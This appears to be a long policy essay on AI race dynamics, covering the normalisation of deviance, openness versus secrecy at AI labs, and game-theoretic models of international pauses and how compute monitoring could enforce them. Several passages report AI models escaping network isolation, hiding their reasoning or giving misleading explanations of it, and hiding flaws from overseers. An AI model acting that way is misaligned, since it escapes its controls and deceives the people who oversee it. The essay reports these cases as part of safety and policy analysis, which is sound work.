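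The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors would expose the company to legal action. A penalty can therefore make a claim about restraint believable even when nobody can watch the work. But the prospectus supports only the fact of a delay, and investors have little reason to sue over whether the company used the time well.

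thezvi accepts that Anthropic is sincere but considers its safety standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think that drawing other developers towards those standards justifies also drawing them towards superintelligence. He wants Amodei to state whether he would favor a pause that included every relevant party. Amodei said in January that he would prefer such a pause, but in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are compatible if he was rejecting only a pause by some developers, which would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. But his reasons also included the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and those would count against a universal pause too.

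### Safeguards that erode without a decision

Both sides of this dispute assume that a company knows what it is giving up. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which safeguards wear away without anyone choosing to weaken them. The paper contrasts this with the "amoral calculator", a decision-maker who breaks a safety rule because the gain exceeds the loss. The developer in the inequality G > s × H + q × F is such a calculator.

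*Normalisation of deviance* happens when people break a safety norm, nothing bad follows, and they come to see the breach as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each flight that survived made the damage look more acceptable, and launch delays made objections less welcome. The night before the launch, engineers from the company that built the boosters warned that the cold could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them because, by then, anyone who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

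Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in such disasters and apply each to AI companies.

| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Equivalent in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch several times | Rivals may release first |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles with eroded seals had returned safely | Earlier models caused no catastrophe |
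| Information that does not reach decision-makers | Operators at Three Mile Island handled faults informally, without systematic reports | Safety researchers' concerns may not influence releases |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the official safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies |

Past success is a misleading guide to risk. If each model release carried a 5 percent risk of a serious accident, there would still be a 36 percent chance of 20 releases in a row without one. Twenty uneventful releases are therefore poor evidence that the risk is below 5 percent, and even weaker evidence about a more capable twenty-first model. The company's estimate of the harm, H in the inequality, still shrinks with each release, although the real danger has not fallen.

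A larger fine or a common rule changes the decision of a company that is calculating its own advantage, but it does much less to a company whose staff believe they are following the rules. Barkett and colleagues therefore expect new requirements alone to be insufficient. They recommend safety teams that can stop a release and cannot be overruled by the managers responsible for the schedule, written answers to safety objections, and fresh evidence of safety for each generation of models. They also want outside investigators similar to those who examine aircraft accidents in the United States.

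Their three historical cases are all disasters, so, as they acknowledge, the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. Many organisations under pressure may drift and then correct themselves, and these rarely become famous case studies. Some of the evidence from AI companies also fits deliberate choice. Several safety researchers have left and complained publicly that their employers put products first, but managers can do that knowingly or by habit.

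Habit explains some of the events of 2026 better than calculation does. Anthropic discovered its three break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs, and a company cannot weigh the harm from an accident it does not know about. Calculation better explains why Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, because the company openly rewrote its policy to take account of its competitors.

The pauses suggest that the drift can be reversed. OpenAI stopped training after the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attack did little lasting damage and OpenAI could have treated it as proof that its systems failed safely, much as NASA had done each time a shuttle came back. Old habits could still return if the next few models cause no trouble and a rival pulls ahead. Keeping the stricter standards of late 2026 would then depend on people arguing for another delay after a year in which nothing went wrong.

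## Why a project is run openly or in secret

People outside a company can argue for another delay only if they know what the company is building. Developers disclose much about some parts of their work and almost nothing about others. A developer may keep quiet to hide that it left out a safeguard, or to protect a dangerous model from thieves.

### Five things that can be open or hidden

A developer can independently disclose or hide a project's existence, how capable its AI is, its methods, the model itself, and its safety record, including test results, incidents and the safeguards in use. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. Even a laboratory that published all of its code could be more open, for instance by letting outsiders watch its meetings through webcams.

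*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so at first even the model's existence was secret. By April the public knew that Mythos existed and was good at hacking, but Anthropic was still withholding the model. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a capability without a model by publishing figures on the progress of its pretraining, the initial stage of training. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026), a partisan blog post, reproduces a message in which Altman says he hopes this transparency will help the field agree to common limits. A company that publishes its model's weights may still reveal little about how it trained or tested the model.

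Secrecy and missing safeguards are also separate matters, as these invented cases illustrate.

| | Well guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | A laboratory tests a model and releases it with the results | A laboratory publishes the weights of an untested model |
| **Secret** | A government isolates and tests its AI at a secure site | A company lets an untested internal model run its research |

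Secrecy makes it easier to leave out a safeguard because it lowers the chance of a penalty. It can also relieve pressure, since a project with no announced release date can take longer over its tests. But a model that nobody outside the developer can use may still escape its controls or help a dishonest employee. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, an Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026 that a model is not safe just because a company keeps it internal.

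### What a firm gains by disclosing or hiding

A firm has to show customers what its model can do before they will pay for it, and investors want evidence of progress. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, so a secretive company may find it harder to hire them. Bostrom adds that openness lets managers compare their own research with outside work. A company can also profit by giving something away and selling what goes with it, such as a free program with paid support. Publishing may lose a company little, because rivals need time to copy an idea even when they are free to use it.

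Outside checking helps a firm that wants to find its own mistakes. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. They can see when a model fails to write working code, but may not notice a hidden flaw for months.

However, a firm that publishes its methods helps competitors copy them, and each additional person with access to a model adds to the risk of theft. News of a breakthrough may also alarm the public, prompt regulators to intervene, or push rivals to work faster.

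A firm that keeps a model to itself can use it to get ahead. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex. He said in September that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before it was generally available, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was also advertising a product that customers could now buy, so his figure may be too high. But if it is roughly right, a company gives up a substantial advantage by releasing a model early.

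These motives encourage firms to disclose selectively. A firm can boast about a new model's test scores while hiding how it achieved them, and it has more reason to publish a good safety record than a bad one. The laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, limit this freedom by requiring large developers to report on the risks of internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report format that would satisfy all three. Under their proposal, developers would file a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They would share most information about possible misuse by insiders with regulators in confidence, since publishing weak points could help an attacker.

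### What a state gains by disclosing or hiding

Governments share some of these motives, but surprise matters more to them. An AI that has found a flaw in an enemy's computer systems is most useful while the enemy does not know about the flaw. A government may also hide a project because it fears that rivals would sabotage it or that its own citizens would object. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing its funding.

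However, a weapon can deter only enemies that know about it, so a state that wants to deter attack has reason to show its strength. A state that wants to calm a rival has reason to show the limits of what it is building. Strength and limits are both difficult to show with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two sides could each go to war expecting to win. A convincing demonstration might also reveal the methods or the flaw that made it possible.

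A state may announce that a project exists but keep the rest secret. In November 2025, the US government compared the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams' opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). The comparison appeared in a public executive order, whereas the wartime US government had tried to hide the Manhattan Project altogether.

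### How openness narrows leads

Bostrom focuses mainly on openness about science and code, where developers publish their algorithms and release their software as promptly as they can. The largest AI companies were already fairly open when he wrote, and OpenAI had recently launched with openness as part of its brand. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed about whether such openness was wise.

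If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. Close rivals make it harder for the leader to pause. If the leader needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its AI is working, a rival could finish first. Close rivals also make it harder to choose a safer but weaker design. If a safeguard made the leader's AI run a hundred times slower, any rival that left it out would take the lead.

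A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards. If each developer had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 27 percent with three developers and 88 percent with 20.

Openness may also bring advanced AI sooner. Bostrom expects safety researchers to share much of their work anyway, so more openness would help capability research more than safety research and could leave safety further behind. He gives AI's earlier arrival less weight than the narrowing of leads because he expects a modest increase in openness to speed up development only slightly.

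He reaches different judgements about different kinds of disclosure.

| What developers disclose | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and analyses of risk | Good, provided they reveal little else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally welcome, because they build trust |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because they help society prepare but may intensify the race |
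| Science and code | Less costly while advanced AI is far away, dangerous near the end of a race |

The last judgement depends on timing, because findings published long before the end of a race would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore start open and become secretive later. But openness gives rivals less reason to rush if it leads them to expect a share of AI's benefits, and a policy that the developer can reverse is a weak promise to share. OpenAI later became an example of such a reversal when it kept its best models closed.

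Recent experience suggests that secrecy does not guarantee a long lead either. The leading US laboratories now keep much of their research private, yet they are normally only a few weeks apart. Staff who change employers carry ideas with them, and researchers working on similar problems often find similar solutions. More openness might still help trailing developers narrow the gap with these laboratories, and Bostrom's warning about a larger group of competitors would then apply.

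### When every finding is shared

Gan considers a more extreme case than Bostrom does and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If every laboratory immediately published every capability finding, they would all work from the same findings, so none could get ahead.

In the earlier example of three tied laboratories, suppose one considers cutting its research enough to delay its AI by a month. When findings are private, the cut lowers its expected payoff by 2.75 percent, of which discounting accounts for only 0.25 percentage points. It also lowers the cumulative hazard by V/3, a third of the value of a month.

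When findings are shared, the same cut delays everyone's AI by a third of a month. The hazard again falls by V/3, but the laboratory now loses only a third of 0.25 percent and has the same chance of winning as before. It accepts the delay if

V/3 ≥ 0.25%/3, or V ≥ 0.25%,

which is exactly the condition under a common rule. The contest disappears because nobody gains ground. The externality disappears because one laboratory's research now moves the whole industry's arrival date by the same fraction as it moves the industry's hazard. In Gan's main example, the average share of computing power spent on capability falls from 50 to 0.06 percent, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

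Real publication falls short of this ideal in three ways. First, a laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start for the length of the delay. With Gan's figures, a three-month lead over two equally advanced rivals raises its chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 38.5 percent. Second, a laboratory can keep part of its research private, and it would most want to hide the findings that gave it the largest advantage. Third, foreign rivals can read what domestic laboratories publish. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model but notes that publication limited to domestic laboratories would also require limiting foreign access.

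If all other laboratories published everything, a laboratory would gain by using their findings and keeping its own secret. Complete publication would therefore need its own common rule and some way to find hidden research.

Gan also assumes that all three laboratories weigh the danger the same way. The paper does not work through a case in which two of them cut their capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power while the third, which denies the danger, stays at 50 percent. For that case, its equations give a probability of catastrophe of about 39 percent if findings are private and about 60 percent if they are shared. Sharing makes the outcome worse because the third laboratory's discoveries also advance the AI of the two cautious ones. This is close to Bostrom's fear that openness gives one careless developer more influence over everyone's future.

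Bostrom and Gan disagree mostly because they consider different degrees of openness and different participants. Bostrom considers partial openness, in which leads shrink but developers still compete to be first. Gan considers complete openness among a fixed group of similar laboratories, where being first is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues' model helps connect the two cases. In it, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity towards its rival, so if openness halves the lead and changes nothing else, safety also halves. If openness halves the enmity too, because the loser can expect a share of the benefits, safety stays the same.

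A policy that moved laboratories part of the way towards Gan's ideal could thus make the race more dangerous before making it safer. Publishing safety techniques avoids most of this problem, because these techniques help a rival become safer without necessarily helping it catch up.

### The gap between internal and released models

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that three to nine months typically passed between a frontier capability's first appearance and its public announcement. The known gap for Mythos Preview is shorter, at least six weeks before the announcement, although Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026. The gap depends on whether one counts to the announcement or to the release.

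Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), calculates from METR's chart of Anthropic's model scores that the best internal model was about five points ahead of the best public one, on average, between late February and late September 2026. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. A small team may have had it earlier, so the gap for that team could have been wider. The result is one blogger's reading of a chart and covers only one developer.

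Some of the best-known incidents and achievements of 2026 involved models that the public could not use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026) reports that unreleased models were linked to the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI paused training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model breached network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). In November, an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof was still unverified later that month, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

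More than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November. According to Business Today's account of the report, the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and some hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it. Employees disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use, limit them to certain customers or stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot test the models, so the size of the gap remains uncertain. But neither company denied the problem in its published reply. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost.

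Given these employees' fears, a company may also hide its work for reasons other than avoiding safeguards. If a model is too dangerous to release, withholding it protects the public from misuse and gives the company exclusive use of its most powerful research tool.

Two proposals would separate these effects by restricting how a developer can use an unreleased model. Brinton would let laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes amending the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose. A laboratory would have to offer a new model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one.

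Such a rule would make safeguards more valuable to a developer, because the developer could not use a model to build the next one until it was ready to release the first to the public. But the rule could also encourage premature release. Under Patel's rule, every month that Anthropic withheld Mythos would also have kept it from using Mythos to build a successor, giving the company more reason to release Mythos before defenders were ready. To enforce either proposal, a regulator would need to inspect internal computing, and internal use is among the hardest things for an outsider to see.

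### The case against developing AI in secret

Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide their progress while using the AI to automate their research. Only a few dozen people would then work on whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of the researchers' warnings mattered. That group might have strong incentives to believe that everything was fine, because fixing a suspected flaw could take months and make the AI less capable. Outsiders who might disagree would not know the question had arisen.

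If a company relied on a flawed AI internally to write code, run experiments and check the results, the AI could also pass its flaws on to its successor or hide them from the people in charge. Nobody outside the company could raise the alarm until it released a product or something went visibly wrong.

Secrecy would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its developers wanted. A few people who controlled a far superior AI could use it to gain power over their rivals, their government or the public. Kokotajlo worries that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to do this, perhaps because they feared being put on trial for earlier reckless decisions.

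Kokotajlo used to favor secrecy because he thought announcing an AGI project would make competitors race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that they would race nearly as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out through spying. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while it was still being kept secret from Congress. He thinks secrecy about AGI could similarly leave the American public ignorant without keeping the project hidden from China.

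OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, which is partial evidence against the claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. An announcement could still lead a company to cut such a pause short. His prediction that companies would use unreleased AI in research has proved largely right, but they have been less secretive about it than he expected. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much AI speeds up their work.

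The AI Futures Project essay proposes a compromise that treats the five kinds of openness differently. The public would learn what the best internal models can do and see the argument that they are safe, but the weights would stay secret to keep them from terrorists. A company might publish its highest internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses. Its employees could publicly criticise the safety argument without permission.

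AI companies are far from full research transparency, according to a METR researcher in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026). For a report on the risks at several AI companies, METR had to show in advance how each question related to the danger of misaligned AI. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail, so it had little chance of finding a danger it had not thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could remove what they did not want published. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all of the material.

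The alternative in the post's title comes from the AI Futures Project's later Plan A, which would let everyone see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or experimental results. Researchers elsewhere could run the same experiments, but nobody could take the weights. This would come close to Gan's ideal, since findings would reach everyone immediately, companies could not keep research private, and China would be a partner. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that this openness would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over China. Companies and governments that benefit from those advantages would be hard to persuade.

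### The case for closed and state-run projects

The best argument for a closed project is Bostrom's argument against sharing code. A secure leader with a long lead has time to pause or use a slower but safer design, and can protect its model from theft. Concentrating development in one project could lengthen that lead and end the race between domestic laboratories.

Gan's condition for a racing laboratory is V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers. With only one developer, it becomes V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule or complete publication. A single closed project can therefore have as much incentive to go slowly as a group of fully open ones, because neither has anyone to beat. But a foreign rival would restore the race. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing laboratories, compared with 75 percent with three and 6 percent under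 a common rule. Two governments might also value victory more than two companies do, which would make their race worse.

A government would face different incentives from a company even without a foreign rival. It should care about more of the harm from a disaster than a company would, since its own citizens would be hurt, and it would not need to please customers. But it is unlikely to fine itself for skipping a test, and it could cite national security to exclude outside evaluators. A state-run project could have stronger safeguards than a private one, or it could be less accountable.

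The United States may already have the legal means to create a centralised AGI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential materials and facilities. The government could in effect ban rival projects by taking most of the computing power needed for frontier training, without formally nationalising any company.

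A congressional commission on relations with China recommended in 2024 that the US create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The article criticises the comparison and notes that AI companies release powerful models for anyone to use, which has no equivalent in nuclear weapons. A project that copied the secrecy of the 1940s would have to take over an industry whose income depends on selling access.

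Bostrom expects governments to be more likely to nationalise AI projects that disclose their capabilities, because officials can see when and where to intervene. He expects disclosure of science and code to make nationalisation less likely, because the technology spreads to too many places for one government to control. OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining progress but not its models would therefore make it easier for a government to take over.

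Some supporters of public control are less interested in winning a race. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a reason for caution about nationalisation, but it does not show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

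In *The Manhattan Trap*, a reply to the Manhattan Project proposals, Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage would justify a crash programme but also makes it dangerous. A rival that held the same belief would have reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the pressure to finish first would make a loss of control more likely. Hiding the project would avoid an open provocation, but a rival that discovered it might assume the worst about its purpose.

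*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If that is correct, a US programme meant to beat China could prompt China to start racing, whether the US announced the programme or Chinese spies discovered it.

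## Restraint between states and how it could be checked

The US government can bind all the leading US laboratories with a common rule, but no authority stands above both the United States and China. If one country promised to restrain its developers and broke the promise, the other could stop cooperating, impose sanctions or use force, but it could not send in inspectors or collect a fine without the first country's consent.

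Governments also have more at stake than profit. A government that expects advanced AI to decide future wars may accept dangers that would frighten a company's shareholders. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this warning.

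A government can also shield its companies from rules by pointing to foreign competitors, and that argument has some force. In Gan's example of three domestic laboratories, the best common rule nearly halted capability research and cut the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. A companion paper, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a foreign country that starts six months behind and keeps racing. Under that rule, the foreign country would take the lead after about 14 months. The best constant pace that preserves the lead uses 2.5 percent of computing power. At that pace the probability of catastrophe is 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if both countries race at full speed.

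Some domestic rules would even increase the danger. A monthly limit on risk slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when its AI is most capable. The rival can then catch up at the most dangerous stage, and in Gan's example the probability of catastrophe rises to 97 percent.

### When the country behind takes the larger risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a gap between hostile states can be more dangerous than a tie, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a longer lead makes the race safer. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win a decisive advantage, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state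 that waits long enough can deploy safely, unless its rival wins first.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, e measures enmity.

A simplified calculation with these payoffs shows why the country behind may gamble. Suppose it will lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing and losing later. Waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.2 − 0.5e, so it deploys if e is above 0.4.

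Suppose the country has caught up and has an even chance of winning safely. Waiting is worth −0.5e and deploying is worth −0.2 − 0.25e, so it deploys only if e is above 0.8. With enmity at 0.6, it would therefore wait, although it would have deployed when it was behind. A country much further behind would also wait. If its chance of winning by deploying early were 5 percent instead of 30, it would deploy only if e were above 0.8.

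The full model produces the same pattern. The most dangerous rival is a hostile country that is behind but close enough to win by cutting corners. The leader may take more risk in response, partly to finish before the other country causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the country behind is weak, that country holds back, and the danger grows only if it catches up.

Export controls that keep a rival behind could make a race safer if the lag discourages the rival, or more dangerous if it tempts the rival to take more risks. Nobody knows which effect a lag like China's, which some estimates put at up to nine months, would have on a hostile government.

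Safety research can also increase the overall risk in this model. In one example with enmity at 0.3, neither country deploys its most powerful version if deploying it carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If research lowers that chance to just under 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements reduce the risk again. Stafford and colleagues report the safest equilibrium in each case, so real governments that failed to coordinate could face a higher risk.

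### What rivals know about each other

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see how much the other knows, though real governments often cannot. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) compare races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both sides'.

They start from Armstrong and colleagues' model but let luck affect the result. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its level of safety, and the first state's chance of winning is

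e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant. The parameter m measures how *decisive* the race is. If one state's performance is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins about 60 percent of the time when m is 2 and 88 percent when m is 10. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because each safeguard a state drops buys a larger increase in its chance of winning.

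The race is at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own capability as when states know nobody's. If states also learn their rival's capability, those that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover a narrow one cut their safeguards to get ahead. In one example, the first effect is stronger when m is below 6 and the second when it is above 6. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the best performer always wins, is the extreme case of a decisive race.

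Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with historical cases.

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability is secret** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capability is public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the US hurried to build its own. In 1961 the US learned that the Soviets had four, while it had 40. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000. If both governments had known the true numbers in 1957, the US would have had much less reason to rush.

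The South African case is less convincing. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979, more than 30 years after the United States, so the gap was not narrow. The cases also illustrate the model rather than test it, because nobody can measure how decisive these races were.

Governments' beliefs about whether speed will be decisive may still explain some of their behavior. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results on nuclear fission. As the estimates narrowed, the US spent more and pressed ahead despite safety worries. A government that expects larger training runs to bring predictable gains in AI might likewise believe that a little extra speed will decide the race.

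The danger increases if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula implies that the states choose up to 45 percent less safety than they would if only the winner could cause a disaster. This figure assumes that neither state knows its capability, that enmity is 0.9 and that both states contribute equally to the risk.

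### How long one country can pause

A leader can use some of its lead to pause, and the pause can last longer than the lead. In Gan's model, the country behind advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, it catches up after

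T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13 percent and u at 3.9, T is 12 months, although the leader started only six months ahead. Gan chose the model's parameters to match the AI Futures Project's guess of 12 months, so the result explains how such a delay could arise but does not confirm it.

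A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls only slightly further, to 27 percent. An agreement helps mainly by letting the pause continue without the follower overtaking the leader. A 24-month mutual pause reduces the probability to 7 percent, and a 36-month one to about 2 percent.

These figures assume that the first country to complete its AI can end the danger from the other country's AI, for example by intervening to stop the project. If the second country completes its AI anyway, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the probability at 79 percent. Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on whether the first country can end that danger, which nobody can check in advance.

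### Why an agreement can run out of time

During a mutual pause, either country could secretly resume work. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the pausing country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

Let q be the chance of discovery in time. Cheating does not pay if

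2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least 32 percent.

"In time" means within the *response window*, the period in which the other country can still restart before it loses its position. For a secret advance by the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting. With a 12-month window, monitoring has to uncover cheating at an average rate of once every 31 months to have a 32 percent chance of detecting it in time, and a shorter window requires a higher rate for the same chance.

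Monitoring costs money, and a country will accept an agreement only if it gains more than the monitoring costs. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with racing. At the start, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country 0.86, so both accept.

The window then shrinks because the countries keep building data centres, and computing power still doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes it sooner.

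| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower needs about 6.9 months to catch up. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

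If monitoring cost half as much, both countries could support the agreement through month 31.8. The model no longer applies after that, because the 36-month pause in Gan's example would end before a cheat could catch up, so this limit does not mean that cooperation fails. If monitoring cost twice as much, it would cost 1.72 at the start, more than the agreement is worth, and the countries would never sign.

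Other changes affect how long the agreement lasts. If the leader needs one month to restart, it lasts only until month 14.8. If computing power doubles every three months, it lasts until month 10.9. If both countries commit to doing the same amount of safety research, and inspectors also verify this, it lasts until month 25.5, because the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

An agreement is harder to sustain between countries with similar resources. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power needs only 4.4 months to catch up, because it relies on its own research instead of copying. No agreement is possible between two such countries at Gan's original monitoring cost, but they could at least begin one at half that cost.

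The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs for which Gan has no evidence. The model assumes that every discovery is true and public, and that countries decide at each review without considering later renewals. It also fixes the window for responding to cheating by the leader at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as the leader's computing power grows, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

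The model also treats a temporary loss of the lead as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited through the whole pause while the follower cheated would still finish first after restarting. Losing the lead temporarily therefore matters only if the other country can do something decisive with a brief lead, such as disabling its rival's defences.

Even when the countries can afford enough monitoring, it is still an equilibrium for both to race. With these payoffs, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a country from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By the same formula, a government that demanded a 90 percent chance of catching a cheat in time would have to spend about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what the agreement is worth.

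Deterrence also depends on a credible threat to restart. Gan's payoffs assume a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race. With the 80 percent risk from Gan's simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the threat would not be credible. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough to make the threat credible. In this case, the agreement is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

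The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for the US and China to pause for five years from 2035. Gan's example suggests that negotiators should either plan for monitoring that improves during the pause or limit how much computing power the countries add. The example does not prove that such a pause would fail.

### What monitoring could detect

In Gan's model, countries can buy any rate of discovery they are willing to pay for. Whether real inspectors could achieve that rate is partly a technical question. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing an agreement on AI chips into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding undeclared existing chips.

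They expect the first two, checking known data centres and tracking new chips, to be feasible. At a known data centre, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that it matches. If doubts remained, they could have the site switched off. New chips could be tracked because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

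Finding undeclared chips is harder. Researchers measure computing power in *H100-equivalents*, multiples of one widely used Nvidia chip. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, mainly from satellite images, if nobody tries to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites.

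The figure is based on a single open analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

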